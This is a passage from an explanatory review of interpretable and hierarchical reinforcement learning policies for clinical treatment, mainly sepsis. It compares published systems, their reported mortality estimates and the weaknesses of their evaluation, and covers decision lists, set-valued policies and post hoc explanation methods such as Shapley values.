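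In the first of two training phases, the team trains the root and then the agents below it. In the second, it retrains the root using the lower agents' values and leaves those agents unchanged. Each lower agent learns only from records in its own branch, so the agent for fluid alone learns from cases in which doctors gave fluid without a vasopressor. This keeps out irrelevant cases, but most of the agent's training data then comes from patients whose doctors thought fluid was enough. If the root sends it a sicker patient, that data includes few similar cases.

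Tan and colleagues reward the system for short-term improvement as well as survival. By their formula, a one-unit fall in blood lactate earns about 1.5 points, and a one-point improvement in a standard organ-failure score earns 0.125. The AI Clinician's developers had deliberately left out such short-term rewards.

### Lower estimated mortality, but from what?

The researchers trained and tested the system on 30,440 patients from a newer version of the Boston database, then tested it on 4,390 patients from Amsterdam. They compared it with several other designs, including single agents that had to choose among all the combinations and a team of five cooperating agents with no upper level.

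| Policy | Estimated mortality, Boston | Estimated mortality, Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 16.27% | 21.89% |
| Single flat agents (two versions) | 19.79% and 20.52% | 29.13% and 28.59% |
| Five cooperating agents, no upper level | 12.74% | 18.56% |
| Full hierarchical system | 9.95% | 17.34% |

The flat agents did worse than the clinicians, which suggests that 3,750 combinations are too many to learn from these records all at once. But most of the improvement over them didn't require a hierarchy. In the Boston data, dividing the treatments among five cooperating agents accounts for about seven of the ten percentage points between the better flat agent and the full system. When the team stopped the agents in the hierarchical system from communicating, its estimated mortality rose to 12.65%, about the same as for the five agents without an upper level.

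The estimates are also weak evidence. They come from a form of importance sampling, and the team reports no effective sample size. With so many possible combinations, few patients are likely to have received treatment that matched the policy for long. The team then converted each policy's score into a mortality rate, using the relationship between expected reward and deaths among patients whom doctors had treated. This assumes the same relationship would hold for patients treated according to the policy.

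Tan and colleagues also point to graphs in which mortality is lowest where the doctors' doses matched the system's, but Gottesman and colleagues had already drawn similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random. The Amsterdam test is more useful than the Boston one. The Boston patients were split at random between training and testing, and Zhao warns that random splits hide differences between hospitals and changes in practice over time. The system still had the lowest estimated mortality in Amsterdam, but its lead over the five cooperating agents shrank to 1.2 percentage points.

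Nobody has reported trying the system with clinicians or patients. Tan and colleagues describe their general approach as interpretable, but they did not test whether anyone could understand the policy.

### A master that chooses which questions to ask

Other developers have used hierarchies for diagnosis, where the computer has to decide what to ask a patient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (Liu, Ngiam and Feng, 2019) describes an early symptom checker by Kao and colleagues that had a separate model for each part of the body and a master policy that chose which model should ask the next question.

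Liao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Disease Diagnosis via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar system for 90 diseases and 266 symptoms. A flat policy has 356 possible actions at each turn, since it can ask about any symptom or name any disease. Their master policy chooses from ten actions. It can call one of nine "workers", each of which asks about the symptoms of one group of diseases, or a separate classifier that makes the diagnosis. A worker returns control to the master when the patient confirms a symptom, when the worker repeats a question, or after five turns.

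On artificial patient records, the hierarchical system made the right diagnosis 50.4% of the time, compared with 34.3% for the flat policy. It also asked far more questions, averaging 13 turns per conversation instead of 2.5. The flat policy barely improved on a simple classifier that asked nothing and was right 32.1% of the time, so the hierarchy may have helped mainly by getting the system to keep asking questions. On records from real patients with one of four childhood illnesses, the hierarchical system was right 69.5% of the time and the flat policy 68.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

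One of the artificial patients had a headache caused by swelling of the brain. The flat policy diagnosed concussion without asking any questions. The hierarchical system's master first called the wrong worker, whose questions revealed that the patient had been vomiting. The master then called the worker for diseases of the nervous system, which found a loss of sensation, and the classifier made the right diagnosis. The master's mistake added three questions. In sepsis, the same kind of mistake could lead to four hours of the wrong treatment.

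This conversation also shows that the upper level can be misleading. The groups follow the chapters of a standard classification of diseases, and the first worker, which belonged to the chapter on mental disorders, asked about neck pain, aches and vomiting. Over the whole test, the master called this worker about three times as often as the average worker, although the nine groups were equally common among the patients. The master had learned which worker was useful to call, and the worker's label was a poor guide to why, so a doctor who took each call as a sign of the likely disease would often be wrong.

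### Weekly and daily decisions

Developers can also divide decisions by how long their effects last. Li, Salvat Niell and colleagues (2024), in *Dyadic Reinforcement Learning*, designed an algorithm for a planned trial with adolescents recovering from a stem cell transplant. For 14 weeks, the algorithm decides each week whether to encourage the patient and a parent to play a game together, and each day whether to send the patient a motivational message about taking medication.

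The daily policy takes the weekly decision into account, because a game can affect a family's mood for days. The weekly policy ignores any effect that one week's decision has on the next. This simplification could lead to worse decisions, but the algorithm performed well in simulations that included such effects.

Li and colleagues say they used a hierarchy mainly to cope with noisy data and to make the method interpretable to health scientists. These scientists need to criticise the design before the trial begins, and separate weekly and daily rules give them two smaller things to examine. This is a more modest aim than explaining a dose to a doctor at the bedside, and a hierarchy seems better suited to it because the levels match differences the scientists already recognise, and the scientists have weeks to study the rules. But Li and colleagues tested the algorithm only in simulation and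 did not measure whether the scientists understood it better.

### Do levels make a policy easier to understand?

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts hierarchical policies as interpretable, alongside rules, decision trees and equations. It also describes systems whose developers gave the levels readable labels or plain-language descriptions.

Levels should make a policy easier to follow. Senior doctors often decide on a general plan and leave the details to colleagues or, in one case in the 2023 study, to the software. If the root agent recommends treating only the kidneys of a patient in shock, a doctor can see the mistake before considering any dose.

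Having two levels can also give clinicians a way to specify how they want a policy to behave. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* that separate rewards for the two levels can express instructions that a single reward based on the current state and action cannot. For example, an upper-level reward can depend on which option came before, so developers could discourage a policy from switching directly from large amounts of fluid to diuretics. The team's experiments with people did not involve medicine. Also, a reward can only discourage a dangerous sequence, so forbidding one would require a fixed rule.

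*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between simulatable models, which a person can take in whole at once, and decomposable models, in which a person can make sense of each part. A hierarchy should make a policy decomposable, but splitting a decision does this only if the resulting parts make sense to a person.

Tan and colleagues' system has more than a dozen agents, all neural networks. The root bases its decision on 16 numbers, which the program computes from 44 measurements. Eight describe the patient now and eight summarise the previous 12 hours, with recent readings weighted most heavily. This gives the policy information about the patient's trend, which the AI Clinician lacked. But each number combines all the measurements and their products with one another, so none corresponds to anything a doctor would recognise, and a doctor who reads the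 root's decision can't see the reasons for it.

The parts are also harder to question separately than the diagram suggests, because in the mixture branch the vasopressor dose depends on the proposed sedation. If a doctor accepts the vasopressor but refuses the sedative, the software should recalculate the vasopressor dose, since a screen that simply let the doctor cross out the sedative and keep the rest would be misleading. Recalculating may still be easier than with a flat policy, because the agents for each organ are already separate.

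The root agent also chooses again every four hours. The system uses the mathematics of options, but its options last only one step, so they divide treatment by organ without describing what comes next. Clinicians wanted to know the patient's expected course under each plan. An option that described a sequence, such as "restore the pressure, then reassess," could help with that in a way that "treat the circulation" cannot.

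### Mistakes that start at the top

An early mistake in a hierarchy limits every later choice. If the root chooses to treat only the kidneys, no agent below it can recommend a vasopressor, however low the patient's blood pressure is. Suppose the root is right 90% of the time, and the organ agent and then the dose agent are each right in 90% of the cases where every earlier choice was right. The final recommendation is then right 73% of the time. A flat policy can go wrong only once because it makes a single choice, but that choice is much harder. A doctor using a hierarchical policy can correct some of these errors by checking the root's decision first.

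Training the levels separately can also produce a worse policy, even when each level does well on its own objective. Suppose a lower policy is trained only to restore blood pressure. A large amount of fluid restores it in 90% of patients but leaves them with too much fluid in their bodies, and only 70% of those patients survive. A smaller amount restores it in 80%, of whom 85% survive. If half of the patients whose pressure doesn't recover survive in either case, overall survival is 68% with the large amount and 78% with the smaller one. The lower policy would choose the large amount because it restores blood pressure more often.

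Li and colleagues note that many hierarchical methods may find the best policy that fits the hierarchy, or the best policy for each part, without finding the best policy overall. Liu and colleagues call hierarchical learning a natural choice for medicine but warn that training is harder, and that lessons carried over from one task can make the final policy worse. Liao and colleagues trained their levels together, and their system was right more often than an earlier one with separately trained levels (50.4% against 45.2%). The earlier system also had no separate classifier for the diagnosis, so joint training may not explain the whole difference.

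Labels cause a further problem when the computer finds its own options. A physician chose the branches in Tan and colleagues' system, so the label "kidneys" at least refers to the kidneys. Some methods instead let the computer discover useful subgoals during training. An option found this way might combine a little fluid, a falling dose of sedative and a particular range of lactate, because those happened to occur together in survivors' records. Developers could name such an option, but the name would be their interpretation of it.

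### Twenty people and a talkative robot

No published study appears to have compared how well clinicians understand hierarchical and flat treatment policies, or what they decide after seeing each. In the closest test, *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) built hierarchical and flat versions of a program that decides whom a robot addresses in a group conversation and what kind of remark it makes. The hierarchical explanations covered these decisions in stages, such as whether to speak to one person or everyone, and whether to start a topic or respond to one.

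The researchers fitted decision trees to imitate each version, then used a language model to turn a path through the trees into a short explanation. They showed these explanations to 20 people recruited online. In 80 comparisons of the two kinds of explanation for the same clip, participants chose the hierarchical one 45 times and the flat one 23 times, and judged both acceptable seven times and neither five times. The preference for hierarchical explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.014).

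Participants' satisfaction ratings were slightly higher for the hierarchical explanations (3.59 against 3.34), but this difference could easily be due to chance. More importantly, participants predicted what the robot would do about as well with no explanation as with either kind. Nigro and colleagues suggest that prediction may have been too difficult because several remarks were often reasonable. In sepsis, too, several treatments are often reasonable.

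Intensive-care doctors might do better, since they know far more about sepsis than these participants knew about the robot. They might also have less patience for three levels of explanation. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving doctors the same recommendations in flat and hierarchical form, with an upper-level mistake in some of them, such as treating only the kidneys of a patient in shock. They could then count how many doctors noticed the mistake in time to change the treatment.

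## How can a treatment policy be made readable by design?

A doctor can see what each level of Tan and colleagues' hierarchical system chose, but not why. With an interpretable policy, the doctor can read the whole rule. Doctors already use many rules like this, such as giving 30 ml of fluid per kilogram in early sepsis. Learning a new rule from data is harder, because a rule simple enough to read may be too simple to treat patients well.

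### If-then lists

In 1985, Gail and Simon proposed a one-sentence rule for treating breast cancer: patients aged 50 or under with a progesterone receptor level of 10 or less get chemotherapy alone, and everyone else gets chemotherapy with tamoxifen. They chose these variables by clinical judgment. In *Using Decision Lists to Construct Interpretable and Parsimonious Treatment Regimes*, Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2015) devised a way for a computer to find such rules, known as decision lists.

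Each condition in a list compares at most two measurements with cut-off values. The computer tries every possible first condition and keeps the one with the best estimated outcome. It then looks for a second condition to add, and continues until the gain from another one is too small to distinguish from noise. Using data on 647 patients from a trial in chronic depression, it produced this list:

1. If the score for physical symptoms of anxiety is above 1 and the score for mental slowing is above 2, give the antidepressant nefazodone.
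2. Otherwise, if the overall anxiety score is above 23 and the sleep disturbance score is above 2, give psychotherapy.
3. Otherwise, give both.

The list uses four of the 50 recorded variables, and a patient who meets the first condition doesn't need the other two scores. A conventional formula fitted to the same data combined 24 variables. Zhang and colleagues estimated that patients' average depression score after treatment would be 12.9 under the list and 11.8 under the formula. Lower scores are better, so the more readable policy was about a point worse. The difference was smaller in the breast cancer data, where an estimated 65% of patients would survive three years without disease under the computer's list and 66% under a formula.

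The same team extended the method to treatment in stages. In Zhang, Laber and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, the computer works backwards from the last stage, as in the toy model of sepsis. At each stage it first fits a flexible, opaque model of the Q-values, then looks for a short list that loses as little as possible compared with that model. Suppose a condition sends every patient in a group $R$ to treatment $a$. The estimated loss, averaged over all $n$ patients, is

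$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i\in R)\left[\max_{a'}\hat Q(x_i,a')-\hat Q(x_i,a)\right]$$

where $x_i$ is what doctors know about patient $i$, and $I$ is 1 for patients in the group and 0 for the rest. Zhang and colleagues call this the "price paid for interpretability". If 40 of 100 patients are in the group and the opaque model prefers treatment A for 30 of them, giving A to all 40 costs those 30 nothing. If the other ten lose half a point each, the price is 5/100, or 0.05. The computer also gets a bonus for conditions that cover many patients and use few measurements, since otherwise it could keep the price at zero by picking out tiny groups.

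They applied the method to a trial in bipolar depression. Every patient took a mood stabiliser, and the question was whether to add an antidepressant (bupropion or paroxetine) or a placebo. The first-stage rule was:

1. If the depression score is above 8.625, add bupropion.
2. Otherwise, if the score is 4.875 or below and the patient is not white, add paroxetine.
3. Otherwise, add a placebo.

The second stage, six weeks later, covered patients who had started on placebo and not improved:

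1. If the score for elevated mood is 0.875 or below, add bupropion.
2. Otherwise, if the depression score is above 8.5, add bupropion.
3. Otherwise, add paroxetine.

A psychiatrist would probably ask why race matters. The article gives no reason, and its summary of the recorded variables doesn't mention race. In a neural network, the same dependence could easily have gone unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues regard such rules as hypotheses for clinicians to criticise and for new trials to test. These trials assigned treatments at random, so confounding is much less of a worry than it is for most sepsis policies.

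### Choosing among what doctors already do

Intensive-care records rarely come from randomised trials, and a policy that departs far from the recorded treatments is very hard to evaluate. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2026) therefore start by fitting a decision tree that predicts doctors' treatment choices. The tree sorts patients into groups, called leaves, using a series of questions about each patient. The new policy may choose only among the $k$ most common treatments in each leaf.

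If $k$ is 1, the policy always picks the most common treatment. If $k$ is larger, it picks among the top $k$ in the same proportions as the doctors:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\hat p(a\mid s)}{Z_k}$$

Here $\hat p(a\mid s)$ is the share of patients in the leaf who got treatment $a$, and $Z_k$ is the combined share of the top $k$ treatments. Treatments outside the top $k$ have probability zero. In practice, the software would show the $k$ options and leave the choice to the doctor.

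A leaf might hold 100 patients, of whom 50 got treatment A, 30 got B, 15 got C and 5 got D. With $k=2$, $Z_k$ is 0.8, so the policy chooses A with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B with probability 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. In importance sampling, a patient who got A has a weight of 0.625/0.5 = 1.25, and a patient who got B has a weight of 0.375/0.3 = 1.25. The 80 patients who got A or B therefore count equally, and the other 20 have a weight of zero. The last column below assumes that the patient faces the same kind of leaf at six decisions in a row, which cover 24 hours in four-hour blocks.

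| Policy | Patients who still count after one decision | Weight of each | Still count after six decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A ($k=1$) | 50 of 100 | 2 | 1.6% |
| A or B ($k=2$) | 80 of 100 | 1.25 | 26% |
| A, B or C ($k=3$) | 95 of 100 | 1.05 | 74% |
| Always D | 5 of 100 | 20 | 1 in 64 million |

An unrestricted algorithm might choose D if four of those five patients happened to do well, but the records would contain too few such patients to check its advice.

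Matsson and colleagues tested the method on arthritis and sepsis. The arthritis data covered 1,565 patients in a registry and eight types of drug treatment. Because patients often stay on the same drug for a long time, the team used separate trees to choose the first treatment, decide whether to switch, and choose the new treatment. The score is 10 minus the patient's next disease activity score, and a disease activity score of 10 is the border between low and moderate. The sepsis data covered 11,482 patients in the Boston database, and the team used the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations and its reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death. The figures are averages over 50 random splits of the data.

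| Policy | Arthritis score | Effective sample size | Sepsis score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What doctors did | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common treatments | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best average outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Four reinforcement learning policies | −1.8 to 0.0 | 3 to 7 | 67.3 to 89.3 | 2 to 19 |
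| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1.3 | 97.9 | 1.6 |

Random treatment got the highest sepsis score in the table, which suggests that scores with such a small effective sample size are too unreliable to use. The scores for the three most common treatments are much better supported. For sepsis, a rise in score from 71.6 to 75.1 corresponds to a fall in mortality from about 14.2% to 12.5%. For arthritis, always choosing the most common treatment corresponds to disease activity 1.8 points lower at each stage.

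These gains may still come from confounding. Doctors sometimes give an uncommon treatment because a patient is unusually ill in a way that the tree doesn't capture. A policy that drops uncommon treatments also drops those patients from its score, so the average improves even if the treatments did no harm. In arthritis, patients who do well on a drug tend to stay on it, and in the largest group in the switching tree, fewer than 7% of patients were likely to switch. The tree accounts for recorded disease activity, but not for every other reason a patient and doctor give up on a drug. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the records contain every confounder.

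The fourth row of the table shows a version meant to improve on the doctors' choices. From the three most common treatments in each leaf, it picks the one with the best average outcome. Its scores are higher, but the effective sample size falls from 629 to 7 in sepsis and from 639 to 17 in arthritis. This makes the evaluation unreliable, even though the policy chooses only among the doctors' three most common treatments.

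### Advice only where doctors disagree

Another way to keep a policy short is to have it give no advice most of the time. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) limited the advice to situations in which doctors treated similar patients differently. They used 15,653 intensive-care stays from the Boston database in which the patient's blood pressure had fallen too low. The policy has four options at each point: no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor, or both.

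The method has several steps:

1. The computer learns which measurements best predict the doctors' choices, and doctors add others that they consider important.
2. It uses these measurements to calculate how similar any two patients are at a given hour, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. For each hour with low blood pressure, it finds all the cases with a similarity of at least 0.95. A treatment counts as a real option if at least 20 of these neighbours got it. If there are two or more real options, the hour is a decision point.
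4. It groups the decision points into regions. If patients in a region who got different treatments also differed clearly in their measurements, it splits the region, because the doctors were probably responding to that difference.
5. It reduces each patient's stay to a sequence of regions and learns the best treatment for each one.

This reduced 102,844 hourly records to 19 regions. The whole policy fits in one chart, and the team could show three versions side by side, each learned with a different reward. The three versions had effective sample sizes of 705 to 785, compared with 1,000 for current practice. All three scored better than the doctors (between −0.48 and −0.30, against −0.67), but the scale is unclear because the article defines one of its rewards as 1 for survival and 0 for death, which can't produce a negative average.

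Zhang and colleagues were more interested in what doctors could find by reading the policy. Patients in region 2 had slightly low blood pressure but otherwise fairly normal results. Doctors tended to give them vasopressors, while two of the three versions of the policy recommended no treatment, which seemed reasonable. In regions 6 and 7, the policy recommended both fluid and a vasopressor for patients who had already had high doses. Those in region 6 also needed a lot of oxygen, so more fluid might have ended up in their lungs. In regions 17 and 18, where patients had the lowest blood pressure, two versions recommended no treatment.

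Gottesman and colleagues had found that their own policies gave the same dangerous advice for the sickest patients, and here a 19-row chart showed it. But the chart didn't show why the policy gave that advice. The team read the notes on 50 patients whose doctors had disagreed with the policy and found general plans, such as reducing the vasopressor as tolerated, but no reasons for particular treatments.

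The framework also simplifies a lot. It gives no doses, and it counts fluid followed by a vasopressor in the same region as "both", so patients who stay in a region longer have more chances to be counted that way. A doctor can read the 19 recommendations but needs a computer to find a new patient's region, because that depends on the learned measure of similarity. Zhang and colleagues hope that tested recommendations could eventually become guidelines that need no computer at the bedside, but someone would first have to describe each region in terms a doctor can check.

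### More than one acceptable treatment

If a policy recommends only a single best dose, the doctor may not know that several others are almost as good, as was often the case with the rebuilt AI Clinician. In *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020) developed policies that return a set of near-equal treatments, so the doctor can choose among them based on side effects, cost or the patient's wishes, which are not included in rewards based on survival.

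The hard part is guaranteeing that every choice in the set is safe. Since the computer doesn't know which one the doctor will pick, Tang and colleagues value a set by its worst member:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\min_{a\in\pi(s)}Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

They then require this worst case to stay within a chosen margin $\zeta$ of the best possible value, $V^*(s)$:

$$V^{\pi}(s)\ge(1-\zeta)\,V^{*}(s)$$

The margin is a percentage because a fixed number of points would matter far more to a very sick patient, whose expected value is already low, than to a healthier one.

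Including every treatment whose ordinary Q-value is within the margin can lead to a total loss larger than the margin, because small losses add up over a sequence of decisions. Suppose treatment A keeps every patient alive until a second decision, and B keeps 95% alive. At the second decision, C saves 80% of the remaining patients and D saves 76%. With a margin of 5%, D is acceptable because 76% is 95% of 80%. B also looks acceptable at the first decision, because B followed by C saves 76% of all patients. But a doctor who chose B and then D would save only 72%, which is 10% less than the 80% saved by A and then C.

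Tang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the doctor will make the worst permitted choice later on. A is then worth 0.76, just inside the margin, and B is worth 0.72, outside it. The software would offer a choice at the second decision but not at the first. They prove that this procedure gives a unique answer if rewards are never negative and patients never return to an earlier state. Patients with sepsis often do so, and the guarantee therefore doesn't apply to them directly. However, the team reports that the algorithm also behaved well in simulations that allowed such returns, and that it found clinically meaningful near-equivalents in the Boston data.

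Such a policy suits the clinicians who negotiated with the software, but a set of doses shows only how much freedom the doctor has, not why those doses were included. The sets are also only as reliable as the Q-values, and a 5% margin means little where those values come from only a few patients.

### Rules mixed with a neural network

Some developers keep the neural network and add explicit rules, an approach known as neuro-symbolic AI. In *Delphi*, Tao, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe such a system for sepsis. Some of its rules come from clinical guidelines. The team derived the others from a neural network it had already trained on the Boston records, by turning patterns in that network's output into if-then rules.

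One example is a rule that if mean arterial pressure is low and lactate is high, the patient should get a medium dose of vasopressor. A patient meets each condition to a degree between 0 and 1. For a patient with a pressure of 55 and a lactate of 3.8, Tao and colleagues put the degrees at about 0.9 and 0.7. The system multiplies these to get 0.63, then multiplies that by its learned confidence in the rule, here 0.8, to get a support of about 0.5 for the medium dose. It then combines the support from the rules with the neural network's Q-values to choose a treatment. A language model writes an explanation of the choice for the doctor.

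A doctor can read each rule but can't work out the dose from the rules alone, because the network also influences it. The rules, which Tao and colleagues describe as safety guardrails, also can't guarantee safety, because a high enough Q-value could outweigh a rule in a weighted combination. The rules taken from the earlier network may also repeat any confounding it had learned.

Delphi's scores on past records are mixed. It scored 1.47 by weighted importance sampling, compared with 0.94 for a version of the AI Clinician. Averaged over 100 resamples of the data, its score fell to 0.78, below the 0.87 of a second version of the AI Clinician. Delphi's score probably depends on a few patients, since it nearly halved on resampling. The article gives no effective sample size.

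Delphi is one of the few systems whose advice doctors have been asked to evaluate. Eight intensive-care physicians rated treatment decisions for 50 real patients without being told whether each decision came from Delphi or from the patient's own doctors.

| Rating | Delphi | Patients' own doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (1 to 7) | 5.01 | 4.54 |
| Understandability (1 to 7) | 5.40 | 4.96 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 5.20 | 4.78 |
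| Would adopt the decision | 83.75% | 78.00% |

The physicians may have been able to guess which decisions came from Delphi. They spent 12.1 seconds on each of Delphi's decisions and 4.2 seconds on each of the others, and Tao and colleagues attribute the understandability score partly to the written explanations. If only Delphi's decisions came with an explanation, the comparison was hardly blind. It would also be unfair to the patients' doctors, who could presumably have explained their decisions too.

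In a second comparison, which covered 30 items, physicians rated Delphi with explanations and an ordinary reinforcement learning policy without them. Delphi scored 4.0 for safety and 4.8 for understandability, while the ordinary policy scored 3.8 and 4.5. The two systems also made different recommendations, so it is hard to say what produced these small differences in scores. When physicians rejected Delphi's advice, the most common reasons were that it left out key factors (30%) and that it was too simple (25%). An unclear explanation accounted for 20%.

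### Does readability cost performance?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that developers should not use an opaque model for a serious decision if a readable one performs as well. She points out that an explanation added after training can't match the opaque model in every case, because if it did, it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore misdescribe the model for some patients, and a doctor can't tell which ones.

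Rudin also disputes the common belief that opaque models are more accurate. For data made up of meaningful variables, such as age and laboratory results, she finds that the difference in accuracy is often small. When many models fit the data about equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them. One of her examples is a short rule that uses age, sex and the number of earlier offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It was about as accurate as a proprietary system used in American courts.

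The objection to requiring a short rule is that some diseases may be too complicated for one, so the requirement would harm patients. London's argument for preferring proof to explanation supports this objection. Rudin's examples are also mostly predictions, whose errors researchers can count. It is much harder to show that a simple policy for sepsis doses is as good as a complex one.

The studies above include several direct comparisons:

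| Comparison | Readable | Less readable |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer: estimated three-year survival without disease | 65% (list) | 66% (formula) |
| Depression: estimated score after treatment, lower is better | 12.9 (list) | 11.8 (formula) |
| Arthritis: predicting doctors' choices, 100 is perfect | 94.9 (trees) | 91.8 (neural network) |
| Sepsis: predicting doctors' choices, 100 is perfect | 86.9 (tree) | 88.1 (neural network) |

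*Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (Matsson, 2025) reports a similar result across four clinical tasks. Readable models that used the latest measurements and a few simple summaries of the patient's history predicted doctors' choices about as well as opaque models did. Predicting these choices is useful for evaluating policies, but a model that predicts them well does not necessarily improve on them.

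Simulations can show when a short rule fails, because the researchers know the best possible rule. In one of the 2015 simulations, the best rule added and subtracted four measurements, which a list of cut-offs can only approximate. Giving everyone the same treatment scored 2.00, the list scored 2.89 and a formula scored 3.37, so the list achieved about two thirds of the formula's gain. In the 2016 simulations, lists beat an opaque method that averages many trees in 14 of 15 comparisons, perhaps because simpler rules are less likely to fit noise. But in three of the five simulated diseases, the best rule was a set of cut-offs, which gave the lists an advantage.

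Choosing the right inputs may matter more than the form of the rule. Ferstad, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied remote monitoring for young people with type 1 diabetes, where a policy determines how to target support, in *Learning Explainable Treatment Policies with Clinician-Informed Representations*. Policies performed significantly better when the team used clinical knowledge to describe patients and actions than when a black-box method produced the descriptions. Clinicians can supply knowledge that a small dataset can't, such as which patterns of blood sugar matter. The result supports involving clinicians early and suggests that using descriptions people can understand need not make a policy perform worse.

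On this evidence, readable policies usually perform only slightly worse than opaque ones and sometimes just as well, though they can perform much worse when the best treatment depends on many measurements at once. For sepsis, the main argument for Rudin's view is that no one has yet shown that opaque policies have a benefit large enough to justify the loss of readability. Matsson and colleagues tested four reinforcement learning policies, but the effective sample sizes were too small to show whether the policies were better or worse than a tree.

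The evaluation was better because the policy stayed close to what doctors did, which kept the effective sample size high, not because the policy was a tree. A neural network restricted to the same common treatments would have shared this advantage. The tree's advantage over such a network is that a doctor can check its groups and object to them.

### What a readable rule can still get wrong

A short, clear rule can still be wrong because of confounding. A decision list learned from the earlier example of 200 patients would recommend against a drug that lowered mortality. The list would be easy to read and apply, and following it would cause deaths. A doctor who knew the drug might catch the mistake, but if the advice were only slightly surprising, its clarity could make it more persuasive than it should be.

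Rules also become harder to read as they grow. A tree with three questions per patient has at most eight leaves, but one with ten can have 1,024. A doctor could still follow one patient's path through the larger tree, which might be enough at the bedside, but nobody could check the whole policy. The AI Clinician's policy is in a sense already a simple table, with one recommended dose for each of 750 states, but few doctors would learn much from reading it. When Matsson and colleagues first fitted a single tree to the arthritis data, it repeated many of the same questions in separate branches for each previous drug. Splitting the decision into whether to switch and what to switch to removed much of this repetition.

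Staying close to current practice also limits what a policy can achieve. In the leaf with treatments A to D, a policy that allows only A and B changes the treatment of 20 patients in 100. Even if the change lowered those patients' risk of death by five percentage points, mortality in the whole leaf would fall by only one point. A trial would need about 37,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 14% to 13%. This method would also never recommend D, even if D were the best treatment for everyone in the leaf.

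## Can an opaque policy be explained after it has been trained?

Many treatment policies are neural networks, and developers who have already trained one may not want to replace it with a decision tree. They can add a post hoc explanation instead, but different methods explain different things. A doctor who asks why the software recommends a drug may get a correct explanation of something else, such as why it rates the patient as very ill.

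### Which measurements moved the dose?

Feature attribution methods score how much each input contributed to a model's output. The best-known scores, Shapley values, take the difference between the model's output for a patient and its average output, and divide it among the patient's measurements. They use a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who worked together.

Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the software knows only the measurements in a set $S$ and fills in the rest with values from other patients. If $F$ is the set of all measurements, the score for measurement $i$ is

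$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The part in square brackets is the change in output when the software receives measurement $i$. The fraction averages this change over every order in which the software could receive the measurements.

Suppose a policy sets a vasopressor dose from blood pressure and lactate alone. Its average dose is 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. For one patient, the dose is 0.20 given only the blood pressure, 0.12 given only the lactate, and 0.30 given both. Blood pressure adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.18 when it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.14. Lactate adds 0.02 when it comes first and 0.10 when it comes second, so its score is 0.06. The two scores add up to 0.20, the difference between this patient's dose and the policy's average dose.

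The AI Clinician's 48 variables have about 280 trillion subsets, so programs such as SHAP estimate the scores from a sample of them. Filling in the missing values can create impossible patients, such as one whose systolic blood pressure is lower than the diastolic. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that people can deliberately fool SHAP, and they repeat others' advice to keep unrealistic cases out of the calculation.

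The scores also depend on which output the developers choose to explain. Old age might lower a patient's expected survival by 15 percentage points whether the patient receives fluid or a vasopressor. An attribution for the vasopressor's Q-value could then rank age first, even though age had no effect on the choice. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, notes that people who ask why software produced an output usually want to know why it didn't produce a different one. Developers can answer that question by calculating Shapley values for the difference between the two Q-values, where age would score zero. The OVISS team used Shapley values for its vasopressin rule, and readers need to know which output such a chart explains to interpret it correctly.

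### How far ahead was the recommended treatment?

The Q-value gap measures how much better the recommended treatment $a^*$ is than the next best one, according to the policy:

$$\Delta(s)=Q(s,a^*)-\max_{a\neq a^*}Q(s,a)$$

In the toy model of sepsis, the gap between A and B was 0.86 − 0.32 = 0.54, so a doctor who gave B would give up a great deal. A gap near zero, which was common in the rebuilt AI Clinician, means that the choice hardly matters by the policy's estimate. Displaying the gap takes almost no extra work, because the computer has already calculated both numbers.

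Some systems use a similar quantity in training. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that subtracts the overall value of the patient's state from the Q-value of the recorded treatment, so the policy learns more from treatments that seem better than expected. The system doesn't show this number to the doctor.

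A gap between treatments' estimated survival rates means little without a margin of error. If 25 treatments are equally good and their survival estimates have independent standard errors of five percentage points, chance alone will, on average, put the highest estimate about two points above the second highest and about ten points above the true survival rate.

A small gap can also be misleading because Q-values are calculated on the assumption that the policy takes over again at the next step. Four hours on a poor dose may do little harm if the policy then corrects it. A doctor who intends to keep the patient on the alternative for a whole day needs a comparison of the two plans over that day, which the gap doesn't provide.

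### Which past patients mattered?

Developers can also look for the records that most influenced a recommendation. They could remove one past patient from the data, train the policy again and see how much the Q-value changes. Retraining a neural network for every record would take far too long, so they estimate the change instead.

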